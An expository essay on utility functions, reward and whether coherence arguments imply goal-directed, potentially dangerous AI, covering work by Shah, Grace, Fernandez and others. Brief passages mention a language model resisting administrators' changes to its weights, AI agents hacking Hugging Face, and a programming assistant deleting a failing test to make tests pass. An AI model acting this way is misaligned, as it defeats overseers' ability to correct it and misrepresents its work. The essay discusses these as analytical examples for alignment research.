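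A theorist also has to decide how to score a history that stops. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action earns a reward of 1 at every step, while a risky one earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. If the first step's reward is multiplied by 1/2, the second's by 1/4, and so on, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. This calculation assigns zero reward to the steps the agent doesn't survive to reach. If all the other rewards were negative, zero would be the best the agent could get, and Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work in which such agents seek their own deaths.

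### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed when it is possible to represent preferences by expected utility. Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which give various outcomes with various probabilities. It assumes four things about the agent:

1. Given any two lotteries, it prefers one or is indifferent (completeness).
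2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C (transitivity).
3. If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B when the alternative is C in both cases (independence).
4. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B (continuity).

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

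The fourth condition allows an observer to measure utilities. The labourer's utilities were 10 for being paid for pumping, 3 for going home and −2 for pumping for nothing. Someone who didn't know these numbers could ask him what chance of being paid would make pumping as good to him as going home. He would answer 5/12, since (5/12 × 10) + (7/12 × −2) = 3. On a scale where being paid is 1 and pumping for nothing is 0, going home is therefore 5/12.

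In this theorem, the numbers describe preferences the agent already has. James Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, thinks this makes "maximise your expected utility" misleading advice. An agent whose preferences meet the theorem's conditions is already maximising expected utility, and any other agent has no such utility function to maximise.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also left open what counts as an outcome, and this choice affects whether an agent seems consistent. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes Emily, who can't decide between a red mug and a blue one and more or less arbitrarily buys the red. Someone then offers her £1 to swap, and she refuses. If an outcome is just which mug and how much money she has, she seems inconsistent, because she had no preference between the mugs but turned down a free pound. If outcomes also include giving up something she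 already owned, she may simply dislike doing that. A history includes what she used to own, so a utility function over histories can always make this distinction.

### Utility and reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, usually describe goals as rewards for individual steps. The online essay *Utility versus Reward function* discusses when such rewards are equivalent to a utility function over histories, if each reward can depend on everything that has happened so far.

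If the agent knows how many steps there will be, rewards and utility functions over histories are always equivalent. Adding up the rewards gives a utility. To turn a utility into rewards, we can choose any policy as a baseline and, after each step, calculate the expected utility if the agent followed the baseline from then on. The reward for each step is the change in this expected utility since the previous step.

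Suppose a man's history has utility 1 if he pumps on both of two days and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is to toss a coin each morning to decide whether to pump. His expected utility starts at 1/4. Pumping on the first day raises it to 1/2, so his reward is 1/4. Pumping on the second day raises it to 1, so his reward is 1/2. His total reward is 3/4, which is his final utility of 1 minus the initial 1/4. The initial 1/4 is fixed, so the same actions maximise his total reward and his utility.

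This equivalence can fail when there is no last step. Bounded rewards can still be converted into a utility function if later rewards are discounted, but a utility function can't always be converted into rewards. Suppose a watchman lives forever and must accept or refuse a bribe each day. A history has utility 1 if he never accepts a bribe and 0 otherwise. If the baseline is to accept every bribe, his expected utility under it is always 0, so every reward is also 0. He then gains no reward by refusing, even though refusing forever would have utility 1.

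A better baseline helps only if the rewards can grow without limit. Suppose the reward on day t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. For a first bribe to lower the watchman's total by 1, the penalty has to be 1,024 on day 10 and over a million on day 20. If penalties were bounded, a late enough bribe would hardly change the total, but under the utility function a bribe on day 20 is just as bad as one on day 1. So no bounded reward function of this kind would rank all the watchman's policies correctly.

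The equivalence between utility and reward functions assumes that an agent can calculate its expectations perfectly, so the two can also differ in practice. According to *Utility versus Reward function*, utility functions are most useful when a designer knows which results would be ideal, and reward functions when the designer knows which moves are good but not what results they should lead to.

### Preferences that rewards can't express

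Most reinforcement learning uses a simpler reward, called a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that maximising the expected total of a reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions that someone's preferences over histories must meet for Sutton's proposal to be true.

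If a reward may depend on the whole history, the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern are enough. The reward for a step is then just the change in utility from adding it to the history. But an agent might need a perfect memory of its past to calculate this. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, which makes the utility of a history take this form:

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

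Here *t* is the first step, *h* is everything after it, *r* is the reward for a step, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that can depend on the step. If two futures begin with the same step, that step can shrink or remove the difference in their utility, but it can't reverse which is better.

Some ordinary preferences break this rule. Suppose a labourer serves two households and thinks it fair to fill their cisterns on alternate days. Each day he prefers to go to the house he didn't serve the day before. His ranking of the same two futures therefore depends on what he did yesterday, so no Markov reward can express it. A designer can fix this by adding yesterday's house to what the agent observes today.

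Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already proved that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, and gave efficient algorithms for checking whether a task has one. Some of their examples depend on what an agent would do in a situation it never reaches. Suppose two labourers act alike except that one would raise the alarm if the pump house caught fire, which it can't. Their policies lead to the same histories. Bowling and colleagues therefore treat the policies as equally good, and no utility function over histories could rank one above the other.

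Other preferences don't fit any utility function over histories. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals that maximise one thing while keeping the average of another within a limit. For example, a water company might want as much profit as possible but accept at most a 1% risk of contamination. Plan A makes a profit of 5 with no risk. Plan B makes 10 but has a 2% risk, so the company prefers A. If the company must toss a coin before starting either plan, and tails means doing nothing, with no profit and no risk, then Plan B has an expected profit of 5 and a risk of 1%, which is within the limit. Plan A has an expected profit of 2.5, so the company now prefers B. This breaks independence, because adding the same coin toss to both plans has reversed the preference.

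### A function for every policy

The company's preferences don't fit any utility function over histories, but what it *does* fits one perfectly. This is true of any agent with a deterministic policy, meaning one that prescribes exactly one action after every partial history. Call the policy π and score complete histories like this:

- U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π prescribes at that point;
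- U(h) = 0 otherwise.

**In every environment, π has the highest expected utility of any policy.**

The proof is short:

1. An agent that follows π takes the prescribed action every time, whatever it observes. Its history is therefore certain to score 1, and its expected utility is 1.
2. No history scores more than 1, so no policy can have an expected utility above 1.
3. So no policy does better than π.

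For example, a labourer might pump first, then pump again if the foreman is watching and rest if he isn't. The utility function assigns these scores to his two-action histories:

| First action | What he sees | Second action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | Foreman watching | Pump | 1 |
| Pump | Foreman watching | Rest | 0 |
| Pump | Foreman gone | Pump | 0 |
| Pump | Foreman gone | Rest | 1 |
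| Rest | Either | Either | 0 |

If there is a 70% chance that the foreman stays, the labourer's policy has an expected utility of (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 1) = 1. Pumping both times has an expected utility of (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.7. The labourer's policy would still score 1, and so still be best, at any other probability, so the function fits him whatever he believes about the foreman.

Any policy that might act differently from π at some point scores less than 1, so the only other policies that score 1 are those that differ from π only in situations that never arise. For the water company, the observations would include which plans are on offer. The function then gives 1 to choosing A from the plain pair and B from the pair with the coin toss. These choices don't need to be consistent with each other, because the function scores them as parts of different histories.

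In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used nearly the same construction when they asked whether a suitable reward function exists for training artificial agents to do what their users intend. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as it should. Then a designer can reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. This works if the agent can keep its history in H whatever the environment does. But Leike and colleagues point out that a reward function's existence doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn it from a reasonable amount of data. To write it down, the designer would already have to know which histories belong to H.

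The score has to be all or nothing if histories can end early. Suppose instead that the agent gets one point for each step on which it follows π, and that π's first action is to drink from the poisoned cistern. An agent that drinks dies with one point, while an agent that doesn't drink but then follows π for ten steps gets ten, so π isn't optimal under this scoring. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the history in which the agent drinks and dies scores 1, and every history in which it doesn't drink scores 0.

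The bound on the scores also matters. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers an agent that, like AIXI, assigns some probability to every computable hypothesis about its environment. Under certain assumptions, one of which he admits may not be plausible, the expected utility of every policy is undefined if the utility function is unbounded. A function that gives only 0 or 1 avoids this problem.

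### Agents that act at random

The proof assumed that the policy prescribes a single action each time. Suppose that at some point a man pumps with probability 0.7 and rests with probability 0.3. If his highest expected utility is 1 after pumping and 0.8 after resting, his policy has an expected utility of at most (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.94. He would do better to pump every time. The same is true whenever one action is better than the other, because an average of two unequal numbers is below the larger. So a policy that mixes actions can be optimal only if the actions it mixes are equally good.

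A function can easily make pumping and resting equally good by giving 1 to any history in which every action is one the policy *might* have taken. The man's policy is then optimal, but so are pumping every time, resting every time and tossing a fair coin. The function doesn't reflect the 70%, so an observer who cares about those odds needs something else to explain them. Models of inverse planning can explain them by assuming that agents sometimes choose worse options by mistake.

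An even simpler function gives every history the same score. Every policy is then optimal, whether or not it involves chance. We can therefore know that *some* utility function fits an agent without observing its behaviour.

### Paying to go in a circle

Economists and philosophers often defend transitivity with the example of someone who violates it. Suppose a collector has mug A and ten pennies. She pays a penny to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. She now has the mug she started with and only seven pennies. If she keeps trading, a dealer can take all her money.

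Suppose a utility function scores only states, and a state consists of which mug she has and how many pennies. If each swap took her to a state she preferred, then:

U(A, 10) < U(B, 9) < U(C, 8) < U(A, 7)

So she prefers having mug A and seven pennies to having mug A and ten, which she could have had by refusing every swap. Unless she likes losing money, her choices don't make sense.

A utility function can instead score histories, giving 1 to any history in which she pays for each swap in the order A, B, C, A, and 0 to every other history. Her three pennies then buy her a history with the highest possible score, so the dealer hasn't tricked her out of anything. People pay for merry-go-round rides and get off where they got on, and nobody thinks this shows that their preferences are irrational.

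The collector behaves the same way in both descriptions. Calling her irrational assumes that only mugs and money matter to her. That is a sensible guess about most collectors, but it isn't part of the theorem, and her swaps alone can't show whether it is true of her.

### Could behaviour ever reveal inconsistent preferences?

Philosophers noticed this problem well before it became a topic in AI safety. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes Amartya, who chooses a medium slice of cake when offered a small, medium or large one, but would choose the small slice if offered only small and medium. If the outcomes are just slices of cake, he prefers medium to small and also small to medium. But perhaps he wants a big slice and thinks it rude to take the biggest. Then taking the medium slice when there is a larger one is a different outcome from taking it when it is the biggest, and his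 preferences are consistent.

Dreier calls this kind of solution fine individuation, because it counts options as different when they differ in any way the agent might care about. He argues that, taken far enough, it threatens to make the conditions of decision theory trivial. Suppose a woman chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday, and Z over X on Wednesday. If options are individuated finely enough, these choices don't form a cycle, because the Y she rejected on Monday (Y-on-Monday-instead-of-X) is a different option from the Y she chose on Tuesday (Y-on-Tuesday-instead-of-Z).

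An observer also can't test her by offering her the two Ys together, because each Y would then have a different alternative and would no longer be the same option. Dreier calls preferences "impractical" if nobody could ever act on them, and no possible behaviour could reveal such preferences. He concludes that nobody could reveal intransitive preferences through behaviour alone.

His remedy is to ask people whether they were distinguishing the options so finely. If the woman says the day made no difference to her and Y was just Y, her preferences really are intransitive. This is reasonable for people, but the evidence for her inconsistency is then partly her own account of what mattered to her. She may be wrong about that, as the shoppers were about the stockings.

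In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the construction from the previous proof against a common argument about advanced AI. The argument began from the collector's trouble. An agent with incoherent preferences can lose money for nothing, and a very intelligent agent would presumably notice and stop. It should therefore look like an expected utility maximiser. Many people went on to infer that it would pursue some goal, and would be dangerous if the goal was even slightly wrong. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out Shah's objection in three steps:

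1. Any behaviour maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So the fact that a system's behaviour maximises some utility function doesn't imply that it is goal-directed.

The first step is the construction, with ties allowed for agents that act at random. The second relies on the ordinary sense of "goal". A robot arm that only twitches, whatever happens around it, has a policy and therefore perfectly maximises some utility function, but few people would say it is trying to achieve anything. If it began to rust, it would do nothing to protect its ability to twitch unless its policy happened to include that.

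AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about an agent observed for any length of time. Whatever the agent did, it could have had a utility function that rated that history above all others. This claim is weaker than the theorem, which also covers everything the agent would have done in other circumstances.

Shah's conclusion is compatible with advanced AI pursuing goals, for instance because people train it to get results. He objects to deriving this from coherence alone. According to the commentary, his argument is sound as far as it goes, but he overlooked a connection between coherence and goals. Others have replied by restricting which utility functions count, or by arguing, as Grace (2021) does in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that coherence still pushes agents towards having goals.

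### What a perfect fit is worth as evidence

Suppose the neighbour finds a utility function over histories that fits the man's behaviour exactly. She would have found one whether he was a poisoner, a wage earner or a machine with no aims, so the fit should not change the probability she gives to his having a goal. For the same reason, she learned nothing from watching him pump on paid days.

The function doesn't help her predict him either. To write it down, she would need to know what he does after every partial history, and then she would have nothing left to predict. If she knows only that he has pumped on each of the last 300 days, a function that gives 1 to pumping on day 301 and a function that gives 1 to resting both fit everything she has seen.

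The man may still have a goal, since the construction fits the plotter, who certainly has one, as well as it fits the twitching arm. A utility function can also still be informative. If the neighbour had guessed in advance that the man's utility depends only on his wages, and had correctly predicted from this that he would stay at home on holidays, she would have learned something about him, because her guess could have been wrong.

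An agent's behaviour can also fit a utility function without the agent having preferences of the strengths the function assigns. Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that we can't work out an agent's degrees of belief and utilities from theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's alone. The construction is an extreme case, since the labourer at the pump doesn't care whether his actions match a list of what he was going to do anyway. To learn what he does care about from a utility function, the neighbour has to rule out functions like this one before she looks for a fit.

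## Restrictions that make a utility function informative

The function in the proof fits the labourer because it can give any two histories different scores, even if they differ only in whether he pumped or rested on one morning. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have proposed several ways to exclude such functions. Some limit which differences between histories can affect the score. Others allow any difference to affect it, but require the function to be simpler than the behaviour or to predict it well. Another approach is to study how agents come to have preferences, since the strange preferences that such a function describes may rarely arise.

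### Scoring only how things are

Suppose the labourer keeps carrying a bucket from the yard to the cellar and back. If his utility depends only on where the bucket is, the first trip suggests he prefers it in the cellar, and the trip back suggests he prefers it in the yard. These can't both be true, so no such function fits him unless he is indifferent. Behaviour can therefore count against a utility function over states, whereas some utility function over histories fits any behaviour.

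Indifference is a large exception, because a function that gives every state the same score fits anyone's behaviour. The neighbour therefore needs evidence that the labourer cares where the bucket is. She might find that he pays a workmate a penny to help him on each trip. She would then also have to assume, as with the collector and her mugs, that he doesn't like losing money, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't supply that assumption.

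The restriction works only if states are coarse, for instance if they consist of where the bucket is and how much money the labourer has. A complete physical description of the yard after three trips would include wet footprints, wear on the bucket's handle and the labourer's memory of what he has done. States this detailed record much of the past, so a function that scores them can still reward him for having gone in a circle. Somebody has to choose the features that make up a coarse state, and they will probably choose the ones that people usually care about.

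Rohin Shah thinks the assumption that an agent cares only about states needs its own defence. The theorem doesn't justify it, because the theorem applies just as well when the outcomes are histories. There may be a good reason for the assumption, such as what the agent's designers wanted it to do.

Coarse states also leave out much that people value. Grace mentions someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't tricked her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris and then come back. A utility function that counted only her final location and bank balance would rate the trip as a loss. A theorist can fix this by scoring the state at each moment and adding up the scores, so that the time in Paris counts too.

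This doesn't help with preferences about how one state came from another. Suppose two labourers want the same job, and the foreman's nephew gets it. The other man may not mind much if the foreman tossed a coin, but resent it if he favoured his nephew, though the nephew has the job either way. Similarly, handing a friend £20 is a gift unless she lent it to you last week, in which case it keeps your promise to repay her. A theorist could add "owes her £20" to the state, just as a designer could add yesterday's house for the man who serves two households. But each addition puts part of the history into the state, and with enough of them the restriction would exclude nothing.

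Defining utility over histories instead of states can reverse a conclusion. Alex Turner, who studies why AI systems might seek power, proved a theorem about agents whose rewards depend on the state they are in. If each state's reward is chosen at random, then for most of the resulting reward functions, a sufficiently patient agent's best policy tends to lead towards parts of the future where the agent can still reach many different final states. Only a few reward functions make it best to do nothing but twitch. If each whole history is instead given a random score, the best policy will usually have no recognisable aim, because histories that people would regard as nearly identical get unrelated scores.

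Turner's theorem doesn't show whether real agents get their preferences in a way that resembles either lottery. For example, developers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner has acknowledged this possible objection, but he thinks it makes little difference.

### Preferences that a rational agent could have

The philosopher John Broome proposed a rule that still lets preferences depend on fairness and promises. Two outcomes count as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. It can be rational to care whether the foreman tossed a coin, so the two ways of giving the nephew the job are different outcomes. It can also be rational to avoid seeming greedy, so Amartya's choices between slices of cake are consistent.

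The rule does exclude some distinctions. The woman whose choices between X, Y and Z seemed to go in a circle was consistent only if Y on Monday was a different outcome from Y on Tuesday. If the day and the alternatives gave her no reason to prefer one Y to the other, they were the same outcome and her preferences were circular. The function in the proof usually breaks the rule too, because it implies that the labourer cares whether he pumps or rests at each of thousands of points, even where nothing about the two histories gives him a reason to.

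To apply the rule, an observer needs to know what it is rational to prefer. Many decision theorists think that rationality governs how an agent's preferences fit together but not what they are about. Grace takes this view in her example of a creature that will give 15 blue balls for a red ball on Tuesdays and 10 on other days. She says the creature isn't incoherent, since it may just value Tuesday's red balls more. Under Broome's rule, it is incoherent unless there could be a reason to care about Tuesdays. Broome accepts that his rule relies on substantive judgements about value, because he thinks the requirement of transitivity would be empty without them.

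For the neighbour, the difficulty is more practical. Suppose the labourer is superstitious and won't pump on the 13th of the month. If she decides the date gives him no reason to prefer working on one day rather than another, she will conclude his preferences are inconsistent. If she lets him care about the date, she can predict he won't pump on the next 13th. People have some unreasonable preferences, and an observer who wants to know what they intend has to allow for them.

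She could relax the rule and recognise any difference that people like him care about. But she would then be relying on what she knows about people, and she would have much less knowledge of this kind if she were watching an animal or a machine.

### A goal simpler than the behaviour

In the *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's point that every behaviour maximises some utility function. He suggests that a system is goal-directed when the most efficient way to predict it is to model it as maximising expected utility. This criterion does not depend on what is reasonable to want.

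"Efficient" could mean that the method saves a particular observer time or effort, as the intentional stance does for someone playing against a chess computer. It could also mean that the method gives the shortest description, in which case a system is goal-directed if the shortest computer program that predicts its behaviour models it as a maximiser.

The twitching robot arm fails the second test. A very short program could predict it by printing "twitch" over and over. Another program could model the world, work out the consequences of every movement the arm might make, and choose the movement that scores highest on a function that gives 1 to the consequences of twitching and 0 to everything else. This program would be longer and its predictions would be no better. The function in the proof has the same problem for any policy. It has to contain the policy to score the actions, so a program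 that uses it will be longer than one that just follows the policy.

For the labourer, the result depends on how much of his behaviour the program has to cover. Suppose a program that can plan in his yard takes 30 lines, and stating that wages are good and tiredness is bad takes two more. If the neighbour wants to predict him in only ten situations, she could list what he does in each and use ten lines. In 200 situations the list would take 200 lines, so the 32-line program would be shorter, provided it predicted him correctly. A goal is therefore the simpler explanation when an agent does many different things that serve the same end.

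Some policies have no short description. Suppose the foreman either stays or leaves on each of 300 days, and a man's choice each morning can depend on everything the foreman has done so far. A table listing the man's action after every possible sequence would need 2³⁰⁰ − 1 entries, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No real agent could follow a policy that required such a table. One of Shah's critics took this kind of limit as a reason to expect intelligent agents to have goals. Shah agreed with the broader point but replied that someone could still build the twitching robot, whose policy has a very short description.

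He replied to Fernandez that the proposal proves too much if people use it to argue that AI is dangerous. Many people with no technical knowledge predict their laptops best by supposing that the laptops pursue some goal, but they needn't worry that their laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection to the first version of the test, which makes goal-directedness depend on who is watching. It doesn't affect the second version, because the shortest program that predicts a laptop doesn't depend on whether the laptop's owner understands computers.

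But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for planning, a program that models the labourer as a maximiser might take only a line or two. Fernandez points out that changing the language changes the length by at most a fixed amount, which is a theorem. This amount hardly matters for a long record of behaviour, but if a neighbour has looked over a wall for only a few mornings, it could be larger than the whole record.

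The test is also hard to use in practice. No general method can find the shortest program that produces a given record. Another commenter noted that researchers would have to work out how a proposed AI system was going to behave before they could tell whether it is best modelled as a maximiser. By then they could answer the question they cared about, such as whether it would deceive its users, without deciding whether it had a goal.

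### Goals that predict behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure of goal-directedness. As Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) explain in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing that the agent is optimising that function. Their example is a mouse in a maze with some cheese. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese predicts its movements well if it keeps moving towards the cheese, but doesn't help predict them if it wanders at random.

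For a single choice between n actions, the measure comes to:

G = max over β of Σ π(a) × log₂[n × p_β(a)]

Here π(a) is how often the agent takes action a, and p_β(a) is how often a noisily rational agent with the proposed utility function would take it. As in inverse planning, β controls how reliably that imaginary agent chooses the better action, and the observer uses whichever β gives the best predictions. Multiplying by n compares the prediction with a guess that all actions are equally likely. If there are several decisions, the observer adds their terms.

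Suppose the mouse reaches a junction where the cheese is on the left. The utility function gives 1 to getting the cheese and 0 to missing it. If the mouse turns left 90% of the time, the best value of β is about 2.2, which gives p_β(left) = 0.9. The measure is then:

(0.9 × log₂ 1.8) + (0.1 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.53

A mouse that always turns left scores 1, the maximum for a choice between two actions, while a mouse that turns left half the time scores 0, because the hypothesis predicts its turns no better than guessing.

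A high score for prediction shows that a goal is informative only if there is some other restriction too. Suppose the neighbour watches a man with a deterministic policy and proposes the function from the proof, which gives 1 to whatever he does. The hypothesis that he is optimising this function predicts him perfectly, so it gets the highest score. To avoid this, she has to name the candidate goal before she sees what he does, or allow the function to depend only on certain things, such as who gets the cheese.

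The first of several problems Rajcic and Søgaard raise is a maze with no cheese. Every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so the mouse could wander at random and still act optimally. They argue that the definition in words is therefore too permissive, since it seems to make any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't affect. The formula avoids this because, if every action has the same utility, p_β(a) is 1/n for every β and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this, but add that 0 is also the highest score any mouse could get in that maze, so a score of 0 doesn't show that this mouse has no interest in cheese.

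An agent may score 0 because it doesn't have the goal or because it had no chance to act on it. A stone that craved cheese would also score 0, because it can't move. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a method by Everitt and colleagues that tries to separate willingness from ability. Researchers first measure what an agent can do in controlled settings, then compare its behaviour with the best it could do given those abilities.

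Observers using the formula can also disagree about what the mouse can affect. Suppose a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. If the observer's model assigns every route the same utility, the mouse scores 0 for wanting to reach the black hole. If the model assigns more utility to getting there sooner, the mouse's choice of route might count as evidence of that goal.

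A harder problem is how precisely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. If there is only one piece of cheese in the maze, all these goals could predict the same movements and get the same score. In a similar example from Rajcic and Søgaard, someone may want to win a tennis match, or to win it by a certain margin. Likewise, a language model trying to keep administrators away from its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, might be resisting one particular change or any change to itself.

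Giving the mouse a choice of cheeses would rule out some of these descriptions, but there are always finer ones. Rajcic and Søgaard think the problem also arises for methods for looking inside a system, so seeing more of the mouse's brain wouldn't automatically solve it.

Other agents complicate the calculation further. Suppose two mice are competing for the same cheese and can see each other. If one heads away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The measure assumes that the decisions of other agents don't affect an agent's utility. Some methods drop this assumption, but the amount of calculation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

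Someone must choose a formal model and candidate goals before measuring goal-directedness. In that sense, Rajcic and Søgaard are right to conclude that nobody can measure it objectively, and that a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system. But the choice doesn't make the result arbitrary. Anybody who uses the same model and goals will get the same score, and the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese can still turn out to be wrong at the next junction.

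### How agents come to have preferences

These restrictions are all assumptions that an observer adds to decision theory. They would be easier to justify if agents with bizarre preferences seldom arose, or seldom kept them. Theorems have not established this, though people sometimes say they have. *There are no coherence theorems*, which Elliott Thornley posted with a co-author in 2023, points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention exploitation or self-defeating strategies. The reasons to meet the theorem's conditions come from separate arguments, such as the one about the collector. It is an empirical question whether real agents meet dealers like hers, notice what they are losing and change.

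Grace thinks agents are under some pressure to become coherent. Shah's argument shows that coherence doesn't logically rule out any behaviour, but Grace replies that it could still make some behaviours much more likely than others. An agent may also be incoherent even though an observer can find a utility function that fits its actions.

In her example, an assistant program offers $5 a week for a gym membership. It then agrees to pay $7 for a membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for evenings only, when it could have had a membership without that restriction for $5. Perhaps it just likes agreeing to things. But if it prefers its user to have a better membership and more money, and weighs these preferences differently each time it compares them, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has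 a reason to change.

This argument treats preferences as something inside an agent and not just a summary of its behaviour. Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy sitting there, while the other can't agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive away once its couple agree. She admits that it isn't always clear which parts of a creature's workings should count as preferences.

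An agent might become more coherent because it corrects itself, because its makers correct it, or because it loses out to more coherent competitors. AI Impacts lists roughly what an agent would need to correct itself. It has to detect the conflict in its preferences, and the likely losses have to be large enough for it to bother. It also has to take the losses as a reason to become coherent, rather than decide that losing money is good because each trade that led to the loss looked good. Finally, it has to be able to alter its preferences.

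Grace expects an agent that does change to end up close to where it started. An agent that is sometimes willing to give ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes 15 will probably settle on about 12, and is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of swaps. She also expects it to pursue its goals more effectively than before. A company that keeps switching between three chief executives with different priorities wastes effort undoing the last one's work, and an agent with conflicting preferences may waste effort similarly.

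She presents these as plausible hypotheses and says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. It has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, since people still choose between gambles in ways that don't fit expected utility when the outcomes are simply sums of money. She also isn't sure that an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. And the pressure doesn't obviously apply to the twitching arm, which has no preferences to come into conflict. Her argument is about what may happen to agents that already care about something, so it is compatible with Shah's claim that coherence alone doesn't give an agent goals.

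The debate resumed in 2026, when a critic argued in a comment on Shah's original essay that it doesn't matter whether an agent *could* have preferences for circular histories, because reinforcement learning would remove them. Training usually rewards later results, and an agent that goes in circles gets worse results. Natural selection likewise works against organisms that waste energy running in circles.

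The critic's example was a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents. The critic argued that agents that cared about arbitrary sequences of small decisions would have been too incoherent to do this. The hack suggests that the agents could pursue a result over many steps, but they may also have had preferences about some of the steps.

Another commenter replied that the critic had supplied a premise that Shah's opponents needed. Those opponents argue that outcomes are what matter to the agent, and that a very capable agent of this kind will do alarming things, such as acquiring resources that people need. Training on results can support the first claim, and AI developers already do a lot of it. The commenter expected powerful systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes but said that no theorem guarantees it. A theorist who defined a coherent agent as one that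 is effective at bringing about future results would be assuming the goals that the argument was supposed to establish.

The reply is right about the logic, but the critic may still be right about most of the agents that developers train. Suppose a program starts each training run with ten pennies, and its reward is the number it has left. If it pays a penny for each of three swaps that bring it back to the mug it started with, it ends with seven. If it refuses them all, it keeps ten. Training will therefore make it less likely to trade in circles. But if swaps were free during training, trading in circles wouldn't lower its reward, so training wouldn't discourage the habit. Even a program that learns to refuse every swap might care either about keeping its pennies or just about refusing swaps.

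Developers can also reward an agent for how it gets a result. They might penalise a programming assistant for deleting a failing test, even if every remaining test then passes. An agent that learned to care about this would have a preference over histories because its developers wanted it to have one. An observer who scored only the final test results would miss that preference.

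## Whether a utility function can encode an intention

Suppose the neighbour somehow learns the true utility function of the man at the pump. It records how much he really cares about each history, including the many that will never happen, so it isn't one of the artificial functions that fit any behaviour. She can then ask whether it shows what he intends.

### When the utilities are enough

A utility function does encode an intention in a favourable case. The table applies the plotter's and the labourer's earlier utilities to four ways a morning's pumping could end.

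| How the morning ends | Plotter | Labourer |
|---|---|---|
| The chiefs die and he gets paid | 10 | 10 |
| The chiefs die and he goes unpaid | 10 | −2 |
| The chiefs live and he gets paid | −2 | 10 |
| The chiefs live and he goes unpaid | −2 | −2 |

If the poison works and the foreman pays, both men end up in the top row with a utility of 10. Their utility functions differ when the poison works but the foreman doesn't pay, and when he pays but the poison doesn't work. These cases may never happen, but a utility function over histories still assigns them utilities, so it can record a difference that the men's conduct has never revealed.

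This works because each man wants a single result and both agree about what the pumping will cause. In other cases, people with the same utility function can have different intentions.

### The two bombers

*Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* (van Hees and Roy, 2007) quotes at length Bratman's example of two bomber pilots, Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber, who both want to help win a war. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. Terror Bomber intends the children's deaths, while Strategic Bomber foresees them as a side effect.

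Suppose both pilots care only about victory, which they value at 10, and the danger of flying, which they value at −1. Then they both give the same score to any given history. They differ only in what they believe will make the enemy surrender. Terror Bomber thinks the children's deaths will, and Strategic Bomber thinks the loss of the plant will. So even a true and complete utility function doesn't determine whether a pilot intends to kill the children.

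More detailed histories wouldn't help a utility function encode the pilots' intentions. A history could include whether the enemy surrendered out of terror or for lack of shells, but pilots who care only about victory would assign both histories the same utility. They would disagree about how probable each history is, and decision theory represents probabilities separately from utilities.

Bratman told the pilots apart by asking what they would do if the children were somewhere else. Van Hees and Roy represent this question with a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events. The tree first branches on whether the school is occupied. Terror Bomber plans to bomb only if the children are there, while Strategic Bomber plans to bomb either way. The pilots therefore have different policies even though they have the same utility function.

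### Choosing between equally good routes

The labourer can walk to the pump by the river or by the road, and he likes the two walks equally. On Sunday evening he decides to go by the river. This gives him a new intention but doesn't change how much he values either walk. If he had decided to go by the road, his utility function would have been the same.

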